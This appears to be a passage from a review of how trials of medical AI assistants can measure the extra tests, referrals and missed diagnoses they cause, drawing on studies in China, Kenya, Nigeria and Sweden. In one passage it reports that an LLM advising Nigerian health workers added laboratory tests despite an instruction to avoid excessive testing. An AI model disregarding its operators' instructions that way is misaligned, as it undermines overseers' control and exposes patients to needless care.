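The estimated effect on users could be too large. The hospital's message may have prompted some people to think about their questions without opening the chatbot, and the formula would count any resulting change as an effect of the chatbot. This is a serious possibility because a 27-point fall in prescriptions is large for what was usually one exchange. It would not affect the 2.7-point estimate, which measures the effect of the whole offer.

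The researchers also withheld the chatbot from all patients of another 62 physicians. Patients without access received similar care whether or not their physician also saw chatbot users, so physicians don't seem to have changed how they treated their other patients. In the months after the experiment, testing remained 1.6 points higher among patients who had been offered the chatbot. This suggests that the extra tests weren't just ones the patients would have had a little later, although Chen and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

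Total spending didn't change, because lower spending on medicines offset higher spending on tests. A trial that reported only the total would have missed both effects. Chen and colleagues could not determine how many of the added tests were useful, or how many of the avoided prescriptions patients needed. The increase in testing may be smaller elsewhere. Visits at this hospital last about nine minutes, patients book specialists directly, and Chinese public hospitals earn more when they provide more services, so the physicians had little reason to refuse a test.

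### Two studies of the same Kenyan assistant

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes and orders at Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a cluster-randomized trial of what Bergamaschi and colleagues call "essentially the same system". The version in the trial runs automatically and interrupts clinicians only for serious problems. The version in the earlier Kenyan encounter study ran only when the clinician clicked a button, and its advice had no observable effect on 62 percent of the decisions that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed.

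| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Treatment plans | 13% fewer errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.7 times as high with AI |
| Patient outcome | Not feeling better after 8 days: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Key tests missing | 32.9% of visits with AI, 36.5% without | Not reported |
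| Unjustified tests | 15.8% with AI, 13.9% without | Not reported |
| Inappropriate referrals | 0.8% with AI, 1.6% without | Not reported |

Neither study found a significant difference in patients' outcomes. Korom's team reached only about 39 percent of patients for the eight-day call, while Agweyu's team lost about 1 percent to follow-up. In the trial, treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

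The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the assistant, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The reversal probably arose because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the 16 clinics, so the raw figures partly compare different clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the assistant group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Korom's team largely avoided this problem by randomly assigning half of the clinicians within each clinic to the assistant.

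The trial largely leaves open whether the assistant induced care. Agweyu and colleagues don't report the number of tests or specialist referrals. They compare only referrals of malnourished children to a nutritionist, which did not differ significantly. Their cost analysis, which they added after the trial, covers medicines and the AI system itself. Antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient with the assistant, and running it cost $0.04. Since clinicians entered their orders in the electronic record, someone with access to it could count the tests in both groups without enrolling more patients. If a fifth of patients had a test, the trial was large enough to detect a change of about 3 percentage points. This assumes that testing was as correlated among each clinician's patients as the researchers assumed treatment failure would be.

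Korom's study reports a 10 percent fall in testing errors, but that figure reflects only missing tests, not overtesting. Physicians rated the tests in each visit from 1 to 5, and only a 1 or 2 counted as an error. A missing helpful test scored 2, while unjustified tests scored 3 and so never counted as errors.

The raters also marked specific problems, and the table's rates of missing and unjustified tests come from those marks. If the differences held across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, about 14,000 fewer visits would have a key test missing and 7,600 more would have an unjustified one. The rise in unjustified tests was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a slight fall to an increase of nearly 5 percentage points. The data show only that Korom and colleagues didn't detect an increase, which is weaker than their statement that no type of failure was more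 common with the assistant.

In their study, the assistant also ran silently for the clinicians without access, recording the alerts it would have shown them. This would be very useful for measuring induced care. By the end, 20 percent of visits with visible alerts still had a serious alert unresolved, compared with 40 percent of visits with hidden ones. The same method works for tests. Suppose an assistant recommends a blood count in 300 of 1,000 visits in each group. If 90 of the 300 patients have the test when the clinician sees the advice, and 30 of the 300 do when it is hidden, the advice induced 60 tests, or 20 for every 100 recommendations.

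### Ratings of notes and results of tests

In both Kenyan studies, physicians judged the quality of care from written records, which the assistant made more thorough. This could improve the ratings without improving the care, and a longer note may also make a doubtful test look justified.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of LLM feedback at two Nigerian clinics. Community health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patients, read a model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated each patient. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes clearly preferred the revised plans, while the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

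The researchers also offered laboratory tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests. This let them count both unneeded tests and missed cases.

| Condition | Test ordered before feedback | Test ordered after | Missed cases before | Missed cases after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
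| Anemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

None of the changes in missed cases was statistically significant. For anemia, the feedback added 5.4 tests per 100 patients and found about 0.2 more cases. About 11 percent of the patients had anemia, so testing 5.4 of them at random would have found about 0.6. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model picked out the patients with anemia. The feedback added these tests even though the researchers had instructed the model to avoid excessive laboratory testing.

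Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they didn't filter out much of the less helpful advice.

For ethical reasons, nobody acted on the health workers' plans, so Abaluck and colleagues could not see what the extra tests would have led to. Testing everyone also works only when the test is cheap and nearly harmless, so researchers can't, for example, give a thousand healthy people an angiogram to find out who needed one.

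### What to measure and for how long

Researchers should choose the outcomes before the trial starts. With seven independent outcomes and the usual 5 percent significance level, an assistant that changed nothing would still have a 30 percent chance of seeming to change at least one. A trial of an assistant could name one main outcome for extra care and one for missed care, and treat the others as supporting evidence. Reasonable follow-up periods might be:

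| Outcome | Follow-up | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90 days, then 1 to 2 years | The later count shows whether tests only happened sooner |
| Specialist visits | 6 to 12 months | Patients may wait months for an appointment |
| Procedures | 1 year | They usually come after several visits |
| New diagnoses, with stage | 1 to 2 years, longer for overdiagnosis | The early excess includes disease found sooner |
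| Missed serious disease | 30 days for emergencies, years for cancer | Untreated disease progresses at different speeds |
| Patients' costs | As long as the care continues | Claims leave out travel and lost wages |
| Anxiety | Soon after results, then at 6 and 12 months | Worry may fade or persist |

Ganguli and colleagues counted a diagnosis as new if it appeared on one hospital claim or two outpatient claims within 90 days but had not met that standard in the previous year. Requiring two outpatient claims helps exclude conditions that a doctor suspected only briefly.

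Missed disease is hard to measure because people who have more tests also have more diagnoses. Counting diagnoses could make the group with less testing look healthier. Emergency admissions, advanced cancers and deaths are better measures, since they depend less on who had a test.

Return visits can also be a misleading measure of patients' health. In Korom's study, 7.9 percent of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. The first group may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. The small drop in return visits at the Chinese hospital is therefore weak evidence that patients were healthier, especially since its records don't include visits to other hospitals.

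### Reporting false alarms beside cancers found

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, is a good model for reporting these outcomes together. It randomized about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those that an AI system rated as highest risk. The results appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and *The Lancet* in 2026.

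| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Called back for more tests | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Cancers found by screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancer detection rose by 29 percent while the false-positive rate barely changed, so the increase was not mainly because radiologists simply called back more women. The detection rate alone could not have ruled out that explanation.

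The last row covers cancers that screening had missed or that grew quickly afterwards. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Most of the other 65 or so would therefore have been found at a later screening or never. Only longer follow-up can show how many were overdiagnoses.

### How many people a trial needs

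Suppose researchers want to detect an increase in specialist visits from 10 to 12 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real increase of that size,

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The result is about 3,800 people in each group.

A trial that randomizes clinicians needs more, because patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome. The number of people must rise by a factor of

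1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × intracluster correlation

With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so each group needs about 7,600 patients and 76 clinicians. Clinicians have strong habits about referrals, so the correlation could be higher. At 0.05, each group would need nearly 23,000 patients.

Low use of the assistant increases the numbers further. The next table assumes that the assistant raises specialist visits from 10 to 12 percent among its users and has no effect on anyone else.

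| Share of the assistant group who use it | People per group, randomizing patients |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 3,800 |
| 50% | 14,700 |
| 17% | 124,000 |

At 17 percent use, a 2-point effect on users becomes a 0.34-point difference between the whole groups. Chen and colleagues could detect an effect with fewer than 6,000 visits in each group only because the estimated effect on users was 16 points.

Trials must also be very large to detect rare harms. Agweyu's team considered extending their trial to study outcomes such as hospitalization and death, but simulations indicated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences.

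### Why overdiagnosis takes longer

The British CAP trial shows how difficult it would be to measure overdiagnosis directly. After 15 years, the group invited to screening had 14 more prostate cancers per 10,000 men than the control group. A trial would need about 520,000 men in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, even without allowing for clustering.

About a third of the invited men had the test. If an assistant raised PSA testing by only 10 percentage points, and overdiagnosis rose in proportion, a trial would need more than 5 million men in each group to detect the increase. Stopping the trial after five years would make a difference in diagnoses easier to detect, but most of that difference would be lead time, meaning cancers that were simply diagnosed earlier. It is therefore more realistic to combine short-term counts with the results of long screening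 trials.

### Linking conversations to medical records

Consumer chatbots are usually not connected to their users' medical records. When an assistant suggests an ECG, the developer can see the conversation and an insurer can see any ECG that follows, but neither can see both. Few patients tell their doctor about the AI advice, so the doctor's notes rarely mention it.

Chen's team matched conversations to hospital visits by putting the chatbot in the hospital's booking system and giving each patient a personal link. This worked for all but 42 of the 998 visits with chatbot use. The method suits an assistant that a hospital provides, but doesn't work for one that people use on their own phones.

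For consumer assistants, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to link their conversations to their insurance records. They should ask for consent before randomizing, since the group people are assigned to might otherwise affect whether they agree. An independent organization could match the records and remove names, so the developer never sees the medical history and the insurer never sees the conversations. Volunteers may still differ from other users, because people who ask about an embarrassing symptom or an unwanted pregnancy may be the least willing to share what they typed.

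Some assistants now let users connect their medical records, which gives the developer data on both their conversations and their care. But users who choose to connect their records may differ from those who don't, and without a randomized comparison the developer can't determine how much of their later care the assistant caused.

### When the model changes

Developers often replace a model before a trial of it is finished or published. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published in June 2026, and they describe their results as a benchmark for one moment. Korom's team changed the assistant while the study was running. In the first month, engineers adjusted its prompts and fixed slow responses. Penda's managers then began coaching clinicians on how to use it and showing them how they ranked against their peers. The assistant reduced treatment errors by 4 percent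 in the first month and 13 percent afterwards, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the software rather than the coaching.

Freezing the model during a trial makes the results easier to interpret but may keep patients on an inferior version. Researchers can instead record which version produced each answer and run every new version on the same set of written cases. The trial's results probably still apply if a new version recommends about the same tests for the same cases, but probably not if it recommends ECGs twice as often.

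A developer can also randomize the update itself by giving the new version to half of its users for a few months. Developers routinely introduce software this way, and with hundreds of millions of users they could detect small differences in how often people report having a test or seeing a specialist. Those reports would be less reliable than medical records, and the comparison would miss any care that both versions cause equally.

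### What regulators require

Rules on monitoring AI systems in use mainly cover medical devices. European Union law requires manufacturers to collect data on how their devices perform after sale, and US rules require them to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Neither specifically requires manufacturers to count the tests, visits or procedures that follow an assistant's advice.

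Many assistants fall outside these rules because their developers don't present them as tools for diagnosis or treatment. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that even AI Consult, a tool for clinicians, was beyond its scope, so the trial relied on ethics committees and an independent safety board. Chen and colleagues describe a California law, signed in October 2025, that prohibits developers from implying that an AI system provides care from a licensed professional. The law doesn't regulate what happens to patients after they use an assistant.

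Incident reports are also unlikely to reveal much unneeded care. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during Korom's study, including two involving deaths, and reviewers found no case in which the assistant's advice had actively caused harm. Incident reporting can catch a missed emergency, but staff have little reason to report an unneeded blood test, and if a procedure goes wrong three months later, they may not connect it to the assistant.
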